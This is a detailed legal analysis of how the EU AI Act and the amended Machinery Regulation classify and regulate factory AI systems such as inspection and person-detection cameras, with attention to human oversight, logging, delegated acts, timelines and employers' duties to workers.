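The wording of the regulation favours the narrow reading. A frozen model does not evolve by itself in any ordinary sense. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. And if every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning".

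The purpose of Part A suggests the opposite. Under Article 6(7) of the regulation, a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and, for example, lacks suitable standards or involves a new technology for which risk assessment methods are uncertain. Frozen models can raise both problems. Nobody can inspect Camera B's model and work out which people it will miss, whether or not it is still learning.

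The Commission's draft guidelines do not mention the phrase. The Commission can add, remove or move categories in the annex, so it could settle the matter without waiting for a court. Until it does, a manufacturer who adopts the narrow reading risks selling a machine without an assessment the law required.

Camera B is clearly a safety component, because the European Commission gives almost the same system as an example: a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and slows or stops the robot to prevent injury. Suppose first that a supplier sells Camera B separately, with a frozen model. It belongs in Part A and needs a notified body on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it belongs in Part B as a protective device that detects people. In the Commission's view, it would still be high-risk under Part B, but the supplier may be able to assess it without a notified body.

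If the robot's manufacturer builds the same camera into the robot and never sells it separately, the broad reading still puts it in Part A, but the narrow reading may put it in neither part. The Machinery Regulation treats a safety component as a product of its own only when somebody places it on the market independently, and robots as such are not on the list. The manufacturer would then assess the robot alone, the second condition would not be met, and Camera B would not be high-risk. This result is hard to defend on safety grounds because the camera would do the same job beside the same people. It is probably the best practical argument for the broad reading, or at least for a prompt clarification.

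### Four harder cases

**Camera A inspecting ordinary brackets** is not high-risk. Its purpose is quality control, and an error sends a good part to scrap or a bad one to packing. The reject gate could pinch a hand, but a fixed guard should prevent that regardless of how the model scores a part. The camera could be high-risk if the plant had no guard and relied on the model to keep the gate closed when a hand was near.

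**Camera A inspecting brake parts** is a harder case, because a missed defect could kill a driver. The inspection is related to safety, so the exclusion for quality control does not clearly apply. But the camera is a component of the inspection line, not of the car. Under the purpose limb, a component has to fulfil a safety function for the product it belongs to, and Camera A does not make the inspection line safer. The wording of the failure limb has no such restriction, so one could argue that a missed crack "endangers" the driver. However, the European Commission ties this limb to the hazards associated with the product and to danger "in the product context", which suggests that the relevant product is the machine containing the AI.

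Even if that argument succeeded, Camera A would probably fail the second condition. An inspection conveyor is not on the Machinery Regulation's list, and the list's two entries for machine learning cover only systems that ensure safety functions. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, which in context means protection against the machine's own risks. Camera A is therefore probably not high-risk even when it inspects brakes. The classification depends on the product that contains the AI and takes little account of what happens to the parts the AI has passed. An employer who wants proper oversight of such a camera has good reason to arrange it, but cannot rely on the AI Act to require it.

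**A furnace optimiser** meant to save energy is a safety component under the failure limb if a wrong setting could push the pressure past what the vessel can bear, even though the optimiser has no safety function. In that case, paragraph 1b overrides the exclusion for optimisers. The Commission similarly reasons that software that optimises combustion in household gas appliances may be a safety component if a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. Software that only plans heating times is not a safety component, since the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill.

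If a mechanical relief valve reliably limits the pressure whatever the optimiser does, the manufacturer can argue that a software error endangers nobody. That argument is weaker if the valve vents hot gas onto a walkway. The manufacturer would need to support the argument with an analysis of how the whole furnace can fail, and could not rely on the software's stated purpose.

The outcome then depends on which product law applies. If the law on pressure equipment requires an outside assessment of the furnace, the optimiser is high-risk. If only the Machinery Regulation applies, the optimiser is probably not high-risk, because it does not ensure a safety function and a furnace is not otherwise on the list. An optimiser in a manually loaded metal press could be high-risk even when the furnace optimiser is not, because such presses are in Part B whether or not they contain AI.

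**Software that assigns tasks by workers' past speed** falls under Annex III of the AI Act because it allocates tasks based on individual behaviour. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. Under data-protection law, automated evaluation of a person's performance at work is profiling, so the supplier of this software probably cannot rely on the exemption.

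Having a shift leader approve each assignment probably does not exempt a task-allocation system from the high-risk rules. The European Commission's discussion of decisions about working relationships includes cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. The same reasoning fits task allocation.

Software that assigns jobs using only order deadlines and machine states does not allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour. It could still fall under another part of point 4(b) if it also determines working hours or rest periods, which the Commission regards as terms of the working relationship. Software that tracks assembly steps, such as the system Nardon and colleagues tested, is a borderline case. The provider may intend it only to prevent mistakes and damage, but if the provider also offers it for comparing workers, it monitors and evaluates performance.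 The AI Act generally prohibits systems that infer workers' emotions in the workplace, so the question of whether they are high-risk would not usually arise.

### Why machinery moved to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act divides the product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products covered by Section A laws. For products covered by Section B laws, only the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a few other provisions of the Act apply, and the high-risk requirements have to come through the product law. The amending regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

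Camera B can therefore still be high-risk, but the AI Act's article on human oversight will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law under powers the legislators have given the Commission. If the furnace optimiser were high-risk through the law on pressure equipment, it would remain directly under the AI Act, because that law stays in Section A. The task-assignment software is also unaffected, because it is high-risk under Annex III.

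The main argument for the move was that a manufacturer of a machine with a learned safety component would otherwise have had to satisfy two regulations, each with its own rules on risk assessment, documentation and conformity. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

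Overlap is a burden, especially for small manufacturers, but it does not fully explain why legislators moved machinery out of Section A. The AI Act already allowed companies to build its checks into their existing risk and quality management. The European Commission wrote in its May draft that companies could then comply with both laws in a single framework and avoid duplication. For products that remain in Section A, the amending regulation also lets the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The legislators could have left machinery in Section A and used this milder remedy. They justified the move by citing the "specific nature" of machinery and the need for simpler rules, but did not explain why the milder remedy would be insufficient.

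The clearest opposition came from trade unions. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), officers of the European Trade Union Confederation, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani object that workers will face two years of uncertainty while the Commission prepares the new requirements. They add that the gap cannot be filled by technical standards, which cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They also fear that an even narrower definition of safety component could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

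The complaint about the two years is only partly fair to the move, because the delay comes from the general postponement of the high-risk rules. The rules for AI in lifts and pressure equipment, which stayed in Section A, start to apply on the same day in August 2028. Meanwhile, as EUROGIP notes, the Machinery Regulation's own essential requirements remain fully applicable. However, the move makes the AI requirements for robots depend on a text that the Commission still has to adopt. If the Commission is late, those requirements will not yet exist when the ones for lifts start to apply.

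Ståhl and Romani are right about standards. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, the legislators allow manufacturers to use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet its requirements for high-risk AI. This helps manufacturers who want to comply, but it does not oblige anyone to provide the record the forklift driver lacked. The fear about braking concerns a possible future change. Under the July definition, a system intended to prevent collisions has a safety function and is therefore a safety component.

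Safety organisations have been more reserved than the unions. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time, but does not argue against it. EUROGIP comes closest to objecting, but its caution about the delegated acts concerns how the Commission carries out the move more than the move itself.

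### The timetable

Three dates matter for factories:

- **20 January 2027:** the Machinery Regulation begins to apply, including its rules on notified bodies for self-evolving safety components.
- **2 December 2027:** the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as assigning tasks by past speed.
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI covered by product law. The new requirements for AI in machinery must also apply by this date.

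The original AI Act would have applied the rules for Annex III from August 2026 and those for product-related AI from August 2027. The legislators postponed both mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. From January 2027, the manufacturer of Camera B will have to meet the Machinery Regulation, and perhaps involve a notified body, about a year and a half before the additional requirements for high-risk AI take effect.

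Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only once its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, if at least one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A supplier who first sells task-assignment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. The recital gives no test for whether retraining the model on a new factory's data counts as a significant design change.

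## What the law requires makers to build in

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. Neither camera has to meet it directly, but it is a useful specification for both. The Commission has to write machinery requirements that reflect the article, and these will cover Camera B wherever it counts as high-risk. A plant that wants proper oversight of Camera A can copy the article into its purchase contract.

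### The interface and the division of work

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online edition of the text as it stood after the July amendments, begins by requiring providers to develop high-risk systems, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The interface is therefore part of the product, and a supplier whose person-detection model sends a signal to the robot's controller but shows nothing to a person has supplied an incomplete product. Making oversight effective is the most demanding part of this duty, but the article sets no figure for it, such as a share of errors that an overseer must catch.

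Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide that most interfaces for overseeing AI are still at a very early stage, and that they should serve both technical and non-technical staff. With Camera A, the engineer would see a rise in rejects as a curve marked with the model version, and the operator would see the same rise as a written request to check the lamp.

Oversight has to address the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The definition of such misuse, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* shows alongside the article, includes unintended uses that result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, a provider doesn't intend operators to press "confirm" 600 times an hour without looking, but this behaviour is easy to predict. If a high-risk system had such a button, its provider would have to design against that habit,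 and forbidding it in the manual would not be enough.

Under paragraph 3, the provider builds some oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Camera B's supplier could build in a check that the lens is clear and ask the employer to move a test dummy through the zones each morning. The provider has to identify both kinds before the sale, so the employer should not have to come up with the morning test itself.

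However, the provider may use "either one or both" kinds, and the paragraph does not rank them. To save money, a supplier might leave out the lens check and tell the operator in the manual to watch the picture. The main obstacle to this is the requirement that measures be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. If the robot can break somebody's arm, an instruction to watch the picture is a poor match for the risk.

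### Five abilities on two screens

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. Camera A's screen could show the share of parts rejected during the shift next to the supplier's expected range, the brightness of the lamp, and a short list of untested conditions, such as oily steel. A screen that shows only the latest picture and a green "AI running" sign does not meet this requirement, because the sign stays green while the lamp dims and rejects increase.

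Camera B's operator needs a floor plan showing both zones, the people the model has detected, and any area the camera cannot see. A lamp that turns green whenever the model detects nobody would be a bad design, because it would also turn green if the model missed someone in the zone or a glove covered the lens.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. Awareness is a modest aim, since an operator may understand automation bias and still press "confirm". For one reject in twenty, Camera A could withhold its score until the operator has judged the part, and then show whether the score matches the operator's judgment. A button that confirms by itself after six seconds fails because it counts the operator's inaction as agreement.

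AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the employer analyses how people respond. It would limit this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in production could cause a real error. If Camera A were set to pass a cracked bracket during a shift, the bracket might end up in packing.

Nobody approves Camera B's outputs, so over-reliance there instead means that people walk up to the arm because they trust it to slow down. A message such as "Area safe, you may enter" would encourage them. Showing the time and result of the last detection test would better help them judge how far to trust the camera.

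The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.83 from Camera A means an 83% chance that the part is defective only if somebody has calibrated the scores that way. Operators may read "Defect: 83%" on a screen as a probability even when nobody has. The screen would help more if it showed the score on a scale with the threshold marked, beside a few earlier parts with similar scores and their gauge measurements. AESIA recommends explaining the general before the particular, fitting the language to the reader and using counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. For Camera A, a counterfactual might be that the part would have passed without the dark line along its edge.

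Camera B has fewer outputs, but using the same red lamp for every stop would still fail. The operator needs to know whether the robot stopped because of a person, a blocked view or the emergency button. An operator who has restarted the robot after ten false stops is likely to assume the eleventh is false too.

Fourth, overseers must be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. With Camera A, this depends partly on the layout of the line. If the operator puts a good part that was rejected back on the belt ahead of the camera, the camera will give it much the same score and reject it again. The operator needs a place beyond the gate to put parts back on the belt, and a way to remove a part that the camera has passed.

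For Camera B, a literal reading of this ability would be dangerous. An operator who doubts that the zone is empty should be able to keep the robot still. But an operator who thinks a detected person is only a hanging cable may be wrong, and must not be able to run the robot at full speed. An "ignore detection" button would fit the words of the article but make the robot less safe. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the provider allow only overrides that slow the robot or keep it still.

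AESIA goes further than Article 14 requires and usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. Its worked examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, where a doctor or an official has time to think. Nobody could follow this advice with Camera B.

The last ability is to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. If a stop icon on Camera A's screen shuts down the model while the belt keeps running, unchecked parts go straight to packing. Similarly, a stop icon for Camera B could end the picture analysis but leave the robot carrying out its last command.

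### Declared accuracy, instructions and logs

Article 15 requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum, but providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it, which gives overseers a benchmark. If Camera A were subject to the article, its supplier might declare that the camera passes 4 of every 1,000 cracked brackets and rejects 20 of every 1,000 sound ones. An operator who found it rejecting 50 of every 1,000 sound brackets would then know that something had changed. A declaration of "99% accuracy" would not show how many errors were escapes and how many were false rejects.

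Under Article 15, a robust system should withstand errors and faults, both its own and those of its surroundings, if necessary with a backup or fail-safe plan. The European Union confirmed in the amending regulation that a system meeting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

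Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the declared figures, the intended purpose, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, the oversight measures under Article 14 and the maintenance the system needs. A supplier of a detector like Silverline's would have to warn about strong overhead lights if it knew or could foresee that they affected accuracy. AESIA relies on these instructions for the first of the five abilities, understanding what the system can and cannot do. But Article 13 is written for the deployer, and a manual kept in the quality manager's office doesn't help the night shift. Because Article 14 concerns the overseers themselves, the few facts they need at the belt ought to be on the screen.

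Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records should help people identify risky situations, help the provider monitor the system after the sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article does not specify which data to record. A useful entry for Camera A would contain the time, picture, score, threshold, model version and verdict.

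AESIA adds that the system should record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the person finally took. Suppose a week's log shows that operators confirmed all 24,000 rejects, half of them in under a second. The engineer would see that the operators' check had become a formality, which a log of only the camera's results would not reveal. The log would also show how fast each operator works, so the employer has to decide who may read it and for what purpose.

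### Ergonomics and planned actions

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, sets out the essential health and safety requirements for machines. The European Union wrote several of them with learned behaviour in mind. From January 2027, manufacturers must meet each requirement that addresses a hazard their machine presents, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

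Unlike Article 14, this annex ranks protective measures. Under section 1.1.2, the manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through the design itself, then add protection against the remaining risks, and only then inform users of any residual risk and the training they need. Camera B's supplier therefore cannot replace a feasible lens check with an instruction to watch the picture. The same section requires manufacturers to enable users to test safety functions, where applicable, and to supply the special equipment for doing so, which is a good argument for including the test dummy with the camera.

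Under Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, manufacturers must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking at least seven principles into account. Two of these are to avoid a work rate set by the machine and to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". If a supplier designed Camera A's inspection line around a confirmation every six seconds, the design would be hard to reconcile with either principle. The Machinery Regulation may therefore cover an oversight job that the AI Act does not.

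The principle on concentration is in tension with Article 14, which calls for people to monitor the system. A manufacturer can reconcile the two by having the machine track what it can measure, such as dirt on the lens or a rising reject rate, and alert the operator when something changes. The operator then depends on the alarm, so someone has to test it too.

Under principle (f), makers should adapt the interface to the foreseeable characteristics of operators, whether or not the machine has self-evolving behaviour. About one man in twelve has difficulty telling red from green, so a status lamp that changes only in colour is a poor choice. Makers can also easily foresee that some operators will wear gloves or hearing protection, or may not be fluent in the language on the screen.

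Principle (g) covers only machines that have at least partly self-evolving behaviour or logic and can work with varying degrees of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine should respond appropriately to people and communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". Camera B's robot could light up the side towards which the arm will move next and display "Slowing down: person in outer zone". Displaying the code number of the next program step would not meet the principle.

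Article 14 contains no requirement this specific. Someone who inspects brackets usually only needs to be able to interpret an output, but a person beside a robot needs to know about a movement before it happens. The "why" need not describe the numbers inside the model, because the operator mainly needs to know what event the controller reacted to. If an objective cannot be fully met given the state of the art, the annex's general principles require the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible.

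The annex's definition of "operator" includes people who clean, repair or move the machine, so a cleaner should be able to understand the display too. A colleague who takes a shortcut past the robot is an "exposed person", not an operator. The robot should respond appropriately to that colleague, but principle (g) does not require it to communicate its planned actions to anyone except operators.

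### Limits, records and correction

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, has three lists that each start at (a), so a reference to just "1.2.1(b)" could mean any of three requirements.

The first list applies to all control systems. Faults and reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning. This rules out the "ignore detection" button much more clearly than Article 14 does.

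The second list contains three requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy. The first is that the control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For example, a learned model that plans a robot's path might send the arm over the operator's workbench because that is the quickest route to the next part. A fixed boundary in a separate safety controller would keep the arm out of that area, whatever path the model planned. Article 14 has no equivalent limit. This limit arguably protects the operator better than any of the five abilities, because it works even when nobody is watching the machine.

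Second, the system must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that ensures a safety function, and the data must be kept for a year. For Camera B, these data would be detections, estimated distances and stop commands. A separate item in the first list requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Both records are "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

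That word makes these records much less useful for oversight than the Article 12 logs. A safety representative who wants to know why Camera B missed somebody on Tuesday cannot use section 1.2.1 to request the records. The manufacturer may still offer the employer a log for that purpose, and a careful buyer would ask for one, but the section does not require it.

Third, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety. The annex does not specify who makes the correction or whether the machine may stop first. The most workable reading is that an operator can always make the robot slow down or stop, and an authorised technician can change the safety model or the zones without waiting for the manufacturer's next release. The requirement is very unlikely to let operators adjust a safety model as they see fit, because the first list restricts settings.

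All three requirements, and principle (g) on planned actions, depend on how the disputed phrase "self-evolving" is read. If the phrase covers only models that keep learning, a manufacturer whose Camera B uses a frozen model does not have to provide the one-year record or announce planned actions. The dispute therefore affects both what operators see on their screens and who assesses the machine.

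The table compares the two laws. The requirements in the left column apply to high-risk systems. An asterisk marks machinery requirements that apply only to self-evolving behaviour or logic.

| Subject | AI Act | Machinery Regulation, Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Tools that allow effective oversight (14(1)) | Interface adapted to operators' foreseeable characteristics (1.1.6(f)) |
| Who protects | Provider builds measures in or assigns them to the deployer, with no ranking (14(3)) | Safe design first, protective measures second, information last (1.1.2(b)) |
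| Monitoring | Overseer can monitor and detect anomalies (14(4)(a)) | Avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration (1.1.6(e)) |
| Over-reliance | Overseer can stay aware of automation bias (14(4)(b)) | Foreseeable human errors must not create hazardous situations (1.2.1, first list) |
| Meaning of outputs | Overseer can interpret them correctly (14(4)(c)) | Machine communicates what it will do and why* (1.1.6(g)) |
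| Override and correction | Overseer can disregard, override or reverse outputs (14(4)(d)) | Correction possible at all times*; no dangerous changes to settings (1.2.1) |
| Stopping | Halt in a safe state (14(4)(e)) | Normal and emergency stops (1.2.4) |
| Limits on behaviour | No counterpart in Article 14 | Defined task and movement space* (1.2.1, second list) |
| Records | Logs that also support monitoring by the deployer (12) | One-year record of safety decisions* and five-year log of interventions and software versions, for authorities only (1.2.1) |

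The Machinery Regulation is stronger on what the machine must do by itself, and the AI Act is stronger on what the overseer must be able to know and decide. Camera B needs both. It needs a boundary that stops the arm automatically, because even an overseer who knows the model is missing people in dark coats cannot stop the arm in time. But the boundary does not show that the model has begun to miss them, so the overseer needs another way to find out.

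### The requirements still to come

Article 8 of the EU's Machinery Regulation, as amended in July, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts adding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. These acts must ensure that the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "are reflected". That section contains Articles 12 to 15 and the rules on risk management, data and technical documentation. The acts must do the same for the relevant requirements of Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after the sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents). They must apply by 2 August 2028.

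The Commission had yet to adopt the delegated acts in August 2026, according to *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), guidance from the Bavarian business association vbw. Ståhl and Romani reported the same month that the Commission had started work on them, but that nobody yet knew precisely how each requirement would carry over. This suggests that no detailed draft was in circulation. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. An act adopted after March 2028 could therefore miss the deadline.

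Until then, manufacturers must follow Annex III as it stands. Industry groups had asked for more time in the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), because companies might interpret the new provisions differently. They wanted to delay the outside assessment of machines that use AI, and to move the five-year log and the rules against tampering to December 2027. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed the request and argued that a delay would itself cause uncertainty and probably lead to machines that do not comply. The July amendments did not include the delay, so the log and the assessment are still required from 20 January 2027.

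Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. They are right about data governance and quality management. But three of the Regulation's requirements apply specifically to machines with learned or autonomous behaviour: the limit on movement space, the record of safety decisions and the duty to communicate planned actions. In some respects these are stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani's argument is much stronger if "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, because only the general requirements would then apply to most learned safety functions until August 2028.

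From that date, the new requirements will apply to systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, whether or not they are self-evolving. Annex III will then contain two sets of AI rules with different conditions. On the Commission's view of the classification, a frozen Camera B sold separately would have to meet the new set even if the old set did not apply to it. A frozen Camera B built into the robot might still not have to meet either set.

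Manufacturers can already prepare by using Article 14 as a guide, since the new requirements have to reflect it. They may also be able to test their designs in real factories. The July amendments let EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in machinery against Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, but each country must first set up a framework for them.

### How much "reflected" requires

Supporters and opponents of the move disagree about how much protection will remain after it. Before the amendments passed, the German electrical industry association ZVEI argued in *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) that the change would not weaken the AI Act's requirements, and pointed out that motor vehicles already had a similar arrangement. Ståhl and Romani want a firm guarantee against a watered-down version, with a clear timetable and a role for trade unions in the drafting. The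 wording of the mandate is better evidence of how much protection will remain than ZVEI's assurance, because ZVEI was predicting the content of rules that nobody had written.

That wording is fairly strong. For safety components in civil aviation, the July amendments require only that the AI Act's requirements "be taken into account", and the AI Act uses the same phrase for cars. The Commission could take a requirement into account and then decide against it. For machinery, the Commission must reflect the relevant requirements and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's, so a delegated act that omitted human oversight would be hard to defend in court. But the wording for products such as lifts is stricter. The Commission may limit AI Act requirements for them only where the product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection", and "consistent" probably allows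 more variation than "equivalent".

The Commission could also leave out parts of Article 14 by judging them not "relevant". For example, it might decide that awareness of automation bias is irrelevant to a system that stops a robot without human approval. That would be a mistake, because people can rely too much on an automatic stop. Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, such as the privacy of workers whom Camera B films all day, but the Commission could leave these out because its mandate is limited to health and safety.

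The duties on companies are hard to fit into the annex because the regulation defines essential requirements as relating to the design and construction of products. A machine can be designed to keep a log, but a company has to report a serious accident to an authority. The Commission must still reflect the articles on quality management and incident reporting in the annex, and it may struggle to turn them into more than features of the machine.

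The list of articles also leaves out Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. When a provider under the AI Act leaves an oversight measure to the deployer, Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions and assign competent people. The mandate creates no such duty for machines, so if Camera B's supplier asks for a test every morning, the employer's obligation to carry it out has to come from workplace safety law.

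The mandate also leaves room for more exact rules. Article 14 had to fit recruitment software as well as lifts, but the Commission can now write rules for machines alone. It could require a person-detection system to show when its view is blocked, or allow overrides only in the safe direction. It could also require logs that the employer and safety representatives may use. Because the mandate refers to "adding" requirements, the Commission would probably have to require these logs alongside the existing records for authorities and keep the word "exclusively" for those records.

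## What employers must provide and what workers can demand

Camera B could arrive with everything Article 14 requires: a floor plan on the screen, a warning for a dirty lens, and a dummy for testing the zones. But if the robot and the shift both start at six, workers probably won't have time to use the dummy. A supplier can recommend arrangements for testing, but only the employer can make them. Someone must be assigned to move the dummy through the zones, know what a failed test looks like, have permission to keep the robot switched off, and be given ten minutes to do all this.

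### Article 26 and AI literacy

Under the AI Act, employers that deploy high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The article doesn't define support, but the most obvious meaning is time to do the job. It doesn't specify how many overseers or hours are needed, and employers can organise their own resources.

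Employers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, before anyone else. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The article itself does not require the employer to consult them. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) object that telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence over it.

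Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely and covers systems like Camera A. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee any individual's level. In recital 8, the European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones.

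An attendance list from a short course may now satisfy Article 4, provided the course took account of what the staff already knew and how they use the system. The list would not show that the night-shift operator can recognise a failing camera, an ability closer to the necessary competence Article 26 requires.

### A gap for machinery

Article 26 will probably never apply to Camera B. The reasoning has three steps:

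1. Sold separately, Camera B is high-risk under Article 6(1), at least in the Commission's view.
2. Machinery now belongs to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in such products, the amended Article 2(2) leaves in force only Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112. Three articles on supervised test environments may follow later. Article 26 is not among any of these.
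3. The delegated acts will not bring it back, because Article 26 is not on the list of provisions they must reflect, and they can add requirements only for how machines are designed and built.

The exclusion has not yet freed any employer from a duty under Article 26, which would have applied to machinery only from August 2028. But Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and Article 2(2), read literally, also removes that duty for high-risk AI in machinery. An employer would then have to support the AI literacy of Camera A's operator but not of Camera B's, although only Camera B can let a robot hit somebody. Neither recital 8 nor recital 42, which explains the move, gives a reason for this, so it looks like a drafting accident. One could also argue that the exclusion begins only in August 2028, when Article 6(1) starts to apply to products. An employer would be wise to train both operators.

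### What workplace safety law adds

Two older EU directives bind employers through national law, whatever technology a machine contains. The Framework Directive on safety and health at work (89/391/EEC) makes the employer responsible for workers' safety in every aspect related to the work. Employers must assess the risks, including those from the equipment they choose, and adjust their measures when circumstances change. If an assessment found that Camera B might miss somebody and the employer then arranged no test, the employer would have difficulty defending that decision.

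The Work Equipment Directive (2009/104/EC) requires machines to be suitable for the job and to stay safe throughout their working life. Where safety depends on how a machine is installed, competent people must inspect it before its first use. Camera B's safety depends on its angle and the light, so this rule fits it well. The directive also requires special inspections after events such as modification work, and loading a new model should count as a modification.

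The rule on periodic inspections fits less well because it concerns equipment that deteriorates. A dirty lens counts as deterioration, but the equipment has not deteriorated if the model starts failing to detect workers after they change into dark winter coats. In that case, a labour inspector would have to rely on the Framework Directive's general duty to adjust to changing circumstances.

The table compares Article 26 with the two directives.

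| Article 26 of the AI Act | Nearest duty in the two directives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Provide suitable equipment and understandable instructions | An express duty to carry out the provider's oversight measures |
| Assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Train workers when new equipment arrives, during working hours and at no cost to them | A duty to appoint an overseer |
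| Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Assess risks, inspect equipment and keep it safe | Monitoring of the model's performance as such |
| Report risks and serious incidents to the provider | Keep records of accidents and report them under national rules | A report to the provider |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Keep the results of inspections | A duty to keep the system's own logs |
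| Inform workers and their representatives | Consult them on how new technology affects safety | Nothing; the directives go further |

The directives support workers' authority to act only in an emergency. Under the Framework Directive, workers who cannot reach their superior must be able to take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger, and must not be put at a disadvantage for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. This protects an operator who presses the stop button as a colleague walks towards the arm, but it is less clear that it protects one who keeps the robot off all morning, with nobody near the zone, because the dummy test gave an odd result.

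The directives require employers to adapt work to the individual, with a view to easing monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate, which Article 26 does not mention. Camera A's operator, who has a reject to confirm every six seconds, therefore has an argument under safety law even though the camera is not high-risk. Both directives protect only workers, so they do not help a customer who receives a cracked bracket.

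In substance, employer law therefore fills most of the gap for the person beside the robot. The most serious omission is probably the employer's duty to report information to the provider. The list for machinery includes Article 72, which obliges providers to monitor their systems after the sale, but not this matching duty. If one plant discovers the problem with dark coats, no AI rule obliges it to tell the supplier, who could warn other plants.

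### The unions' objection and the reply

Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility for new risks should stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology. They do not mention Article 26 in their criticism of the move, but this principle covers it. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, raised the objection in a May 2026 letter to the MEP Arba Kokalari. It asked whether the law would include a binding clause against reducing worker protection, and what evidence supported Kokalari's claim that the existing arrangement disproportionately burdened machinery manufacturers.

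The legislators wanted to remove overlap, and both they and ZVEI promised that protection would not fall. This is a reasonable answer about manufacturers' duties but a poor one about Article 26, which had nothing to duplicate because the Machinery Regulation puts no duties on an employer who merely uses a machine. A better defence would be that workplace safety law already covers the employer, but that argument does not appear in recital 42 and would not account for the logs or the reports to the provider.

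### Works councils in Germany

What workers can demand depends heavily on the country. EU law gives employees of larger companies general rights to information and consultation. In Germany, an elected works council can block some systems until the employer agrees terms with it.

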